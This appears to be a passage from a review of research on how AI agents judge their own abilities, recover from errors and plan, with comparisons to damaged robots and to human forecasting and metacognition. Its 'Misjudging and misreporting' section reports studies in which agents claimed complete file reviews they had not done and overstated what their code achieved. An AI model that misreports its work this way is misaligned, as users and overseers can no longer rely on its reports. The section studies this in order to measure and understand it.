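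*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether models make this decision well by themselves. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or hand it to a person. In most tests, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the rule's accuracy was about 53 per cent, whereas GPT-5-nano did so at 91 per cent. The differences between models did not follow their size or design.

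The researchers then withheld the accuracy figures and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help. The models were overconfident in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, since its inferred estimate was 80 per cent and its true accuracy was 78 per cent. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some cases about toxic comments. An agent with such errors would ask for help about as often as it should, but often on the wrong tasks.

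More reasoning helped most when the model also knew the penalties for mistakes and for asking. With the accuracy figures supplied, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62 per cent of the time. Letting it reason at length left this unchanged, and telling it that a mistake was penalised four times as heavily as asking raised it only to 64 per cent. Doing both raised it to 79 per cent. GPT-5-mini improved from 65 to 73 per cent with more reasoning alone, and to 87 per cent when it also knew the penalties. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the penalty calculation, and it made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training. But the trained model still couldn't reliably estimate accuracy. When the researchers took away the accuracy figures, it invented its own and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

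## Noticing errors and recovering from them

An agent that can't predict which steps will fail may still finish a long job if it notices its mistakes and fixes them. It has to judge work it has already done, which may be easier or harder than predicting failures. This ability matters more in longer jobs, because even a reliable agent will probably make a mistake somewhere in a hundred steps.

### What recovery is worth

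Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. An agent that gets 98 per cent of steps right will complete a 100-step job only 13 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the agent notices a share d of its mistakes and successfully repairs a share r of those it notices. Its effective success rate per step becomes:

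p + (1 − p)·d·r

If the agent notices 80 per cent of its mistakes and repairs 90 per cent of those, its effective success rate per step rises from 98 to 99.44 per cent. With this small increase, it completes 57 per cent of its 100-step jobs. If it noticed only 40 per cent of its mistakes and repaired the same share of them, it would complete 28 per cent. The gain depends on the noticing rate multiplied by the repair rate, so noticing mistakes doesn't help an agent that can't repair any of them.

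Checking can also do harm. Suppose the agent wrongly suspects a share f of its correct steps, and spoils a share s of those while trying to fix them. The effective rate is then:

p·(1 − f·s) + (1 − p)·d·r

If the agent raises false alarms on 5 per cent of correct steps, and a tenth of those alarms spoil the step, it completes about 35 per cent of its jobs. This small rate of false alarms removes half of the gain.

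| Agent | Effective success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Job length at which it has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never notices mistakes | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| Notices 80% of mistakes and repairs 90% of those | 99.44% | 57% | 123 steps |
| The same, with false alarms | 98.95% | 35% | 66 steps |

False alarms matter so much because correct steps vastly outnumber mistakes, and they matter even more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. An agent that got 99.8 per cent of steps right would complete 82 per cent of its 100-step jobs without checking anything, but only 57 per cent with the same imperfect checking. An agent therefore needs to be good at telling its correct steps from its incorrect ones, and a general tendency to doubt itself could make it perform worse.

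These calculations assume that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, but mistakes may cluster in certain jobs. If an agent never fails on half its jobs and gets 96 per cent of steps right on the rest, its average is still 98 per cent. Without checking, it would then complete 51 per cent of its 100-step jobs instead of 13 per cent. The agent may also be worst at noticing the mistakes it is most prone to make. Yax and colleagues found this pattern in questions that a model consistently got wrong.

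One mistake can also lead to others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

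The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so starting from a wrong total does not by itself explain the drop. Even very large models, which were nearly perfect with a clean record, got worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text the way it has been going.

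Self-conditioning affects the recovery formula less than one might expect, because in the formula one unrepaired mistake already ruins the job, so later mistakes make no difference. Repaired mistakes can still do harm if they stay in the agent's context, but the agent in the second row of the table repairs between one and two per hundred steps on average, which may be too few to do much damage. Self-conditioning is a greater risk in jobs that can survive some mistakes, because the agent keeps working as mistakes build up in its context.

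Qwen models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so the problem may now be smaller. But Sinha and colleagues also reviewed descriptions of failed agent runs on three benchmarks, and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, because it is often unclear which step in such a run was the mistake.

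Telling the models to recheck the total on every turn did not work reliably. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. This requires no self-knowledge, but it only suits tasks in which the agent can safely forget what happened earlier.

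### Judging a job while it is under way

An agent that recognises a failing run can change its approach or stop before it wastes more of its budget. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software repair tasks. They gave each of ten OpenAI and Claude models up to 70 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command) per task. After every call, the model estimated its probability of eventually succeeding.

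Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

Early in the tasks, the Sonnet models became better at distinguishing repairs that would succeed from those that would fail, but they later became worse at this than they had been at the start. Their confidence first rose quickly on the repairs that would succeed, then rose slowly on those that would fail, until the difference had largely gone. Such an agent would get its best warning of failure early in a run, and might ignore that warning if it waited for more evidence.

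As they worked, most of the OpenAI models became better at telling which attempts would succeed and which would fail. Several Sonnet models also improved markedly when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted. So the later stages of a run contained useful evidence about success, but the Sonnet models made poor use of it while they were still working.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder repairs, which on average required changes to about 107 lines of code in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the repair, then estimated the chance of success under different conditions:

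- Before the work, it saw the task and could read the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the record of the run after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, meaning the proposed changes to the code.
- In a second kind of review, its instructions were to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, followed by AUROC.

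| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35, 0.62 | +77, 0.53 | +37, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | +32, 0.53 | +65, 0.49 | +31, 0.62 |
| After 50% of the steps | +28, 0.51 | +58, 0.64 | +10, 0.52 |
| After 75% of the steps | +12, 0.53 | +45, 0.64 | −10, 0.52 |
| After the work, ordinary review | +39, 0.58 | +55, 0.51 | +34, 0.55 |
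| After the work, looking for bugs | +26, 0.55 | +40, 0.57 | +20, 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73 per cent of the time on average, about twice its actual success rate. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work averaged 99 per cent, so they could hardly vary enough to rank the tasks.

All three models became less confident during the work, which reduced their overconfidence, but their confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 to 17 per cent between the first and last checks, and it dropped slightly more on the runs that succeeded. An agent that gave up whenever such an estimate fell below 30 per cent would abandon many good repairs. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception because its estimates got better at distinguishing successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

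The Sonnet models in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues showed the reverse pattern. There, the model doing the repair gave the estimates, whereas here a separate agent read the record. One possible explanation is that an outside reader sees an unfinished repair as a sign of trouble, while the agent doing the work sees each step as progress. However, the models and tasks also differed.

Seeing the finished patch did not seem to help. For all three models, the ordinary review had a lower AUROC than the estimate made before any work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success before the work because the repair required the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software behind many web browsers. The reviewer gave the tidy finished patch an 82 per cent chance,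 but it failed.

However, the evidence for this pattern is weak. With only 100 tasks per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the AUROC interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 in the ordinary review. The difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant for any model. The overconfidence is much better established than any ranking of the conditions by AUROC.

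Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85 per cent chance of success to a patch that added a missing field to a search, but the patch failed. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 per cent, after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instructions lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches. A statistical adjustment based on its past results could have corrected its estimates more accurately. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad patches, so the instructions seem to have given them some real information. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

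Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the estimates made before and after the work. Using the lower of the two reduced overconfidence. The higher one gave GPT-5.2-Codex its best AUROC, 0.68, but made that model more overconfident. Asking a second model would not have helped much. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed less often, and 38 per cent of their shared predictions were right.

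The estimating agents could read code but not run it, because running tests might have revealed the answer. Ordinary coding agents do run tests, and a failing test can expose a mistake the agent would have missed by reading. These results probably understate how many mistakes an agent would notice in practice. They are more relevant to work that has no good tests.

### Missing one's own mistakes

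Models sometimes overlook a mistake in their own output that they would correct in somebody else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply starts with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there.

The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

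blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

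Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model is given the same question and the same error both times. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The models could correct these errors, but usually nothing prompted them to start. Tsui traces this to training examples that almost never show someone making and then correcting a mistake. Further training on 5,306 examples that do show this reduced one model's blind spot by 76 per cent.

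Most of these errors were planted, however, and a model may find planted errors easier to recognise than its own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Presenting an agent's work as someone else's may therefore reveal few of the mistakes it missed, and the agent may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the rest.

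*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when models rated their own patches for SWE-bench repairs. In a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and 0.92 when it was asked in the next turn. The ratings of failing patches rose the most.

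The bias depended on the patch's position in the conversation; telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias by itself. The effect was strongest when the model actually had just written the patch. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) addresses the problem by having a new session review the work. It also describes a survey that found no successful self-correction by prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

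Reviewing work in a new conversation doesn't guarantee a good review. Kaddour and colleagues tested reviewers that also saw each patch outside the run that produced it, yet their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Those repairs were harder and the models were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the difficulty of the work can matter more than who appears to have done it.

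### Misjudging and misreporting

An agent that overstates its success may have misjudged its work, for example by believing that a faulty repair will work. Or it may have misreported its work by making a claim that its own record contradicts, such as saying it ran a test that it never ran. Better self-knowledge would help with misjudgement, but it would not necessarily prevent misreporting, because an agent can know that it has not finished and still report that it has.

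*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that isolates misreporting. The researchers gave twelve models the task of reviewing every file in a collection, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. All the files together fit in each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's record.

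By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the omission. Altogether, about 80 per cent of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

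To make these claims accurately, the agent only had to know which files it had opened, which was in its own record. It didn't have to judge whether the work was good. This doesn't prove that the agents knew their claims were false, since an agent might lose track of its record or never consult it. Smyth and colleagues make no assumption about intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they did not test this explanation.

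The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read every file missed 32 per cent of the defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent, and those that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 per cent. Their honesty was still useful, because a user who knows that the review is incomplete can ask for the remaining files to be checked.

The researchers chose large collections of connected files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates may therefore be lower in ordinary work. When they required six of the models to share the work with sub-agents, more runs covered every file, but most reports on the incomplete runs were still misleading. A lead agent that relies on a sub-agent's false report will plan its next steps as if the work were complete.

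Outside a controlled test, it can be hard to tell whether an agent has misjudged its work or misreported it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69 per cent of the unfaithful claims it examined as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent announced that all the tasks were complete. But for some tables, its code stopped before checking the indexes. The agent may have sincerely drawn too strong a conclusion from the two tests.

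### Robots that replan after damage

Damaged robots provide the clearest examples of self-assessment improving a plan. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to work out the shape of its own body. It made a random movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated 15 simulated bodies that could explain them. It then looked for a movement whose predicted results differed most across the simulated bodies, performed it, and used the actual result to improve the simulations.

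After 16 such movements, the robot used its best simulated body to work out how to walk. The researchers then removed part of one leg. After unexpected readings or an outside signal that something had changed, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and planned a different way of moving. It could then keep moving forwards, although its real movements did not exactly match the simulation.

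Choosing informative movements improved the robot's self-model. Before the damage, the robot found the correct body structure in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. After the damage, it misjudged the leg's length by an average of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. The candidate self-models also tended to disagree more when the best one was less accurate, which gave the robot some indication of how far to trust it.

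After the damage, the robot kept its earlier model of how its parts were connected and only had to work out whether any had changed size, which made the problem easier. The researchers also didn't measure how well it would have walked with a worse self-model, so the improvement in planning is less well documented than the improvement in self-knowledge.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, showed that a robot can recover without diagnosing the damage. Before deployment, they simulated an intact six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 ways of walking, each with a predicted speed. When the real robot detects a drop in performance, it tries a promising gait from this collection and measures its speed. It then adjusts its predictions for that gait and for similar ones:

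new prediction = simulated speed + correction from the gaits tried so far

Suppose the simulation predicts 0.30 metres a second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. If the method gives another gait a similarity of 0.5 to the tested one, where 1 means identical, it lowers that gait's prediction by half the shortfall, or 0.10 metres a second. A single failure can therefore rule out a family of similar gaits, such as those that put a lot of weight on the missing leg.

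The robot chooses its next trial by balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty. It stops when it finds a gait that reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. With four kinds of damage, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials. The table compares the median speed of the new gaits with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (metres per second) | Gait the robot found (metres per second) |
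|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds. The collection of predictions is a form of knowledge about the robot's own abilities, and each trial corrects it, but the robot never learns that it has lost a leg. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) makes the same distinction by analogy with patients, who can usually predict which movements will hurt but need a doctor to find the cause of the pain.

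When Cully and colleagues removed the stored collection and searched directly among the robot's 36 movement settings, the search did not find a working gait. This supports functional coupling, because the robot recovered only when it had the stored predictions. However, the collection also limited the search to gaits that had worked in simulation, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the predictions.

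Predicting which actions will work is harder when the robot changes a great deal. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that methods without a model of the robot's body often rely on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the intact one in simulation. Methods that rebuild the self-model can handle larger changes, but they need a lot of data and good sensing. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) had robots learn self-models from short videos and use them to plan movements and recover from damage. When Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested visual self-modelling with blurred or noisy images in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, it became much less reliable, including for damage recovery.

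The approach can extend from short-term goals, such as walking faster, to longer tasks. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) tested damaged robots, including a real six-legged one, on reaching a series of targets among obstacles. The robots learned what they could still do as they travelled and, without human help, recovered most of their ability to move.

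These robots have two advantages over a coding agent. They can measure the result of each trial within seconds instead of relying on their own estimate of it. The damage also stays the same from one trial to the next, so each failure helps them predict how the next attempt will go. A coding agent with good tests has the first advantage, but its next bug may have little in common with the last.

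## Where self-knowledge and planning come apart

The damaged robots acted on what they learned about themselves because their designers had built in a rule for doing so. A language model has no such fixed rule, so it can give a low estimate of its chances of success and then proceed as if the estimate were high. An agent can also plan fairly well with poor estimates if tests, time limits or easy retries make up for them.

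### Confidence that models leave unused

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence twice on each of 100 problems. The models gave the first rating before solving the problem, when they were told not to do any calculation, and the second with their answer. For most models, accuracy was higher when either rating was higher.

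The amount of reasoning did not vary consistently with confidence. Several open-weight models wrote more about the problems they were most confident of solving. The Anthropic models often wrote less about those problems, which could be a sensible way to save effort, but no model reliably reasoned for longer when its confidence was low.

This doesn't prove that the models were wasting effort. The second rating comes after the reasoning, so it can't have guided that reasoning. Low confidence could also justify more effort or less, since a model with almost no chance of solving a problem should stop early.

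A better test is whether results improve when something acts on the ratings. Cao and colleagues built a controller, a program outside the model that reads its ratings and decides what happens next:

1. The model reads the problem and rates its chance of knowing the answer from 0 to 1.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a short reason for that rating.
3. The controller converts the two ratings into a probability that the answer is right. If the probability is high enough, the controller accepts the answer.
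4. Otherwise it orders another attempt, up to a total of four. The model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, and must try a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate agent reads them in random order, without the ratings, and picks one.

One question was in which present-day Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered a first major defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its chance of knowing the answer at 0.30 and its confidence in its first answer at 0.18. The controller ordered all four attempts. Each named a different province, and the judging agent picked the right one.

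The table compares the controller with other ways of using more computation on the same model. The 1,859 questions covered expert-level science, coding and visual reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine: the model criticises its answer and may revise it | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing: a prompt makes the model reason for longer | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
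| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |
| Four attempts, and a separate scoring model picks one | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, and a language model reads them all and answers | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |

The controller scored higher than both methods that made four attempts at every question, at less than 60 per cent of their cost. Self-Refine gained more per dollar, with about 4 points for an extra 16 cents, compared with the controller's 8.6 points for an extra 49 cents.

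These figures don't separate the value of the ratings from the value of extra attempts. Cao and colleagues examined this in a smaller test of 100 questions. A single attempt scored 44 per cent, the full controller scored 47 per cent, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7 per cent. Random retries therefore produced more than half of the gain, and the remaining difference is about one question in a hundred. There was also little room for improvement, because four attempts produced a right answer to only 53 of the questions.

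The ratings clearly helped the controller decide when to stop. The first answers it accepted were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when stopping was random. Stopping at the right moment saves money, but it raises the score only if that money is spent on questions where the model can find a better answer and the judging agent recognises it.

The controller also contains information the model didn't have, because Cao and colleagues fitted its rule for converting ratings into probabilities on 100 problems with known answers, separate from the test questions. The best rule they could write by hand using the raw ratings scored 42 per cent in the smaller test, slightly below a single attempt. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it was the only one of the nine models to meet all their standards for calibration and discrimination. The method may work less well with other models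 or on unfamiliar problems, and they did not test it on the longer tasks that agents do.

Even so, the ratings contained useful information that the model had not used to manage its effort. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it had monitoring without much control. But the models that played software contractors in Barkan and colleagues' study mostly acted on their estimates. Their instructions required a decision after each estimate, whereas a model working on an ordinary question isn't prompted to decide whether to try again. Models may use their self-knowledge mainly when someone gives them an explicit choice.

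### Trying first and splitting later

An agent that can't predict which tasks are too hard for it can try them and see. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that works this way. A language model attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into a few smaller ones, and the model attempts each of those. If any of these fail, the planner splits them again, down to a fixed depth.

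Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. After a failed attempt, the planner might split the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the model then fails to find a mug, the planner splits only that step, into looking on the countertop, in the cabinet or in the drawer.

Prasad and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and TextCraft, a text game in which the agent makes Minecraft items from their ingredients. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

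| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act step by step, with no separate plan (ReAct) | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Write a full plan, then carry it out | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Retry the whole task | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Retry the whole task with notes on what went wrong (Reflexion) | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

ADaPT made about as many calls to the model as the two retry methods, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead over them. It also split harder tasks into more levels, although nothing in the system had predicted how hard they would be. In the tasks it completed, the average depth was 1.9 for items that take two levels of crafting and 2.8 for items that take three.

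The model could not always have predicted the outcome without trying. Prasad and colleagues point out that it might find a mug at once or only after searching some obscure place. Which happens depends on the house, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of its own skills would have to look.

The system still needs one kind of self-assessment, because the model decides whether its own attempt has succeeded. On ALFWorld and TextCraft, it overestimated its success only slightly, since success there is clear-cut, such as whether a mug is on the desk. On WebShop, where a product can match only some of the customer's requirements, the model's reported success rate was more than 30 percentage points above the true rate. As a result, the system often stopped when it should have split the task further.

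Trying first also has a price. Let p be the chance that an attempt at the whole task succeeds, a its cost, and D any damage that a failed attempt leaves behind. An agent with perfect foresight would skip the attempts that were going to fail and split those tasks immediately. Its average saving per task would be:

(1 − p)(a + D)

If half of an agent's attempts fail, each attempt costs 10 cents and failure does no damage, knowing in advance which attempts will fail saves an average of 5 cents per task. In ALFWorld, a failed attempt may leave a mug in the wrong place, but the agent can pick it up again on the next attempt. If a failed attempt instead wipes out data worth $1,000, the same foresight saves about $500 per task. An agent can sometimes avoid that loss by practising on a copy of the data, but it can't take back a wrong email that a customer has already received.

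Even when every action is reversible, an early warning that an approach will fail can save an agent a lot of time on a long task. If the agent would need two days to find out that its approach doesn't work, a warning on the first morning would save most of that time.

### Checkers and parallel attempts

ADaPT struggled on WebShop because it had no reliable outside check. A coding agent can run a test suite to find out whether its repair works, even if it judges its own code badly. A mathematical agent can use a formal proof checker in the same way, and the checker almost never accepts a faulty proof. With a checker this reliable and attempts that take little time or compute, an agent can be very overconfident and still deliver almost no incorrect work.

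Most checkers are less complete. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a faulty repair can still pass them. A weak checker can even lower accuracy. On the visual reasoning questions in Cao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 34.0 per cent when the separate scoring model picked one of four attempts, compared with 36.1 per cent for a single attempt.

A checker also evaluates only finished attempts. It can't predict that the next attempt will fail too, so an agent with a perfect checker may keep trying an impossible task until its budget runs out.

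Making several attempts at once saves time, but it helps less than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. If Sonnet 4.6 had a 48.3 per cent chance on every question, and its attempts were independent, at least one of four would be right 93 per cent of the time, but at least one was right on only 60.5 per cent of the questions. The model's attempts at a given question tend to succeed or fail together, because some questions are easy for it and others are nearly hopeless. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that a model can consistently choose the same wrong answer, in which case more attempts repeat the mistake.

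Parallel attempts still require a way to choose between the answers. The language model that read all four answers achieved less than half of the possible gain, with a score of 53.7 per cent. The solver's confidence ratings were little help in choosing. They varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, and in the smaller test, picking the attempt with the highest rating scored no better than making one attempt. So parallel attempts work best with a good checker, and without one the agent still faces much of the self-assessment problem that they were meant to avoid.

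They also require actions that the agent can try in isolation. A coding agent can write four patches in four copies of a program and keep one, but an agent negotiating with a supplier can't realistically make four opening offers and then withdraw the three worst.

### Clocks, budgets and deadlines

An agent that doesn't know when to give up can follow a limit set by someone else. Prasad and colleagues ended each attempt after 15 or 20 actions, so a stuck model could not search the same cupboards indefinitely. A clock helps similarly, although it shows only the time used, not the work left.

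How well a limit works depends on what the person who set it knew, because a limit that is too short cuts off attempts that were about to succeed, and one that is too long lets the agent keep working on tasks it can't do.

People depend heavily on outside limits, and their own forecasts are often poor. The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished before the study's records ended had predicted 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

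These forecasts were badly biased but still informative. Students who predicted a later date usually finished later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have added three weeks to each prediction and made a useful timetable. The students resemble the agent that overrates its chances on every task but ranks the tasks well.

The students' plans also mattered less than their deadlines. In a second study, 62 students had an outside deadline for a piece of academic work, and 81 per cent met it, but only 39 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. The deadlines had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual finishing times but only 0.23 with the predicted ones. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues randomly gave students one or two weeks to do a one-hour computer assignment. Those with one week finished after 4.3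 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1.

To improve the forecasts, some students in the same experiment were first asked to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but their predictions stayed too optimistic. Others also had to describe how the new assignment might end up taking as long as their past ones. This removed the bias, and on average they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But the typical error was still about two days, because some predictions were now too late instead of too early. These students also did not finish any sooner.

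This result is weak evidence against functional coupling. The students had little reason to change their behaviour, since the assignment took an hour and nothing depended on the predicted date. A more accurate forecast should matter more to someone who must decide which of several projects to accept.

A forecast also matters more when nobody can enforce the deadline. Buehler and colleagues cite the Sydney Opera House, which was supposed to open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. They add that promoters of such projects may deliberately understate the cost to win approval, so these overruns are not all failures of self-knowledge.

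### Brain injuries that affect self-assessment

Deadlines explain how people get work done despite biased forecasts, but the students' forecasts were still quite informative. Brain injuries can make such forecasts less informative. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients with damage near the front of the brain, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe at the side, and 19 healthy people.

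Everybody did two tasks of 200 trials each. In one, they saw two circles for less than a second and said which contained more dots. In the other, they memorised a list of words and later said which of two words had been on it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

Fleming and colleagues measured how well these confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the best separation expected at each person's skill level, with 1 as the ideal score. On the dots, the patients with frontal damage scored 0.46, compared with 0.88 for the healthy group and 0.84 for the temporal lobe group. Yet their average confidence was normal, and they judged the dots as well as the other groups did. The test adjusted its difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy similar, so the evidence for equal skill is that all three groups needed about the same difficulty.

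The frontal patients' ratings on the word task were normal, with a score of 1.04. The same person can therefore assess themselves well on one kind of task and poorly on another. If AI models are similar, we may learn little about how well a model judges its code by testing how well it judges its answers to trivia questions.

The group was small, and the damage spread beyond the area Fleming and colleagues were interested in. But other methods support the same separation. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex can make people's self-assessment less accurate while leaving their perception intact.

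The lesion study is good evidence that a person can do a task normally while judging the results badly, but it doesn't test planning. Counting dots takes a second and involves no choice of subgoals, and the patients gave their ratings after answering. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviews evidence that judgements made in advance may depend on a different part of the prefrontal cortex. A person who judges their results badly may well be unable to plan a long project normally, since planning requires such judgements.

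### When overconfidence pays

An inaccurate view of one's abilities may sometimes be an advantage. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) modelled two individuals who could each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each individual claims the prize if it believes it is stronger than its rival, but it estimates its rival's strength with some error.

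Suppose the prize is worth 3 and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 1. One individual is slightly weaker than its rival and would lose any fight. The rival misjudges the situation half the time and stays away. If the weaker individual claims the prize, it gains 3 without a fight half the time and loses 1 the other half, for an average gain of 1. An individual that correctly saw itself as weaker would stay away and get nothing. Overconfidence also stops individuals from giving up prizes they would have won.

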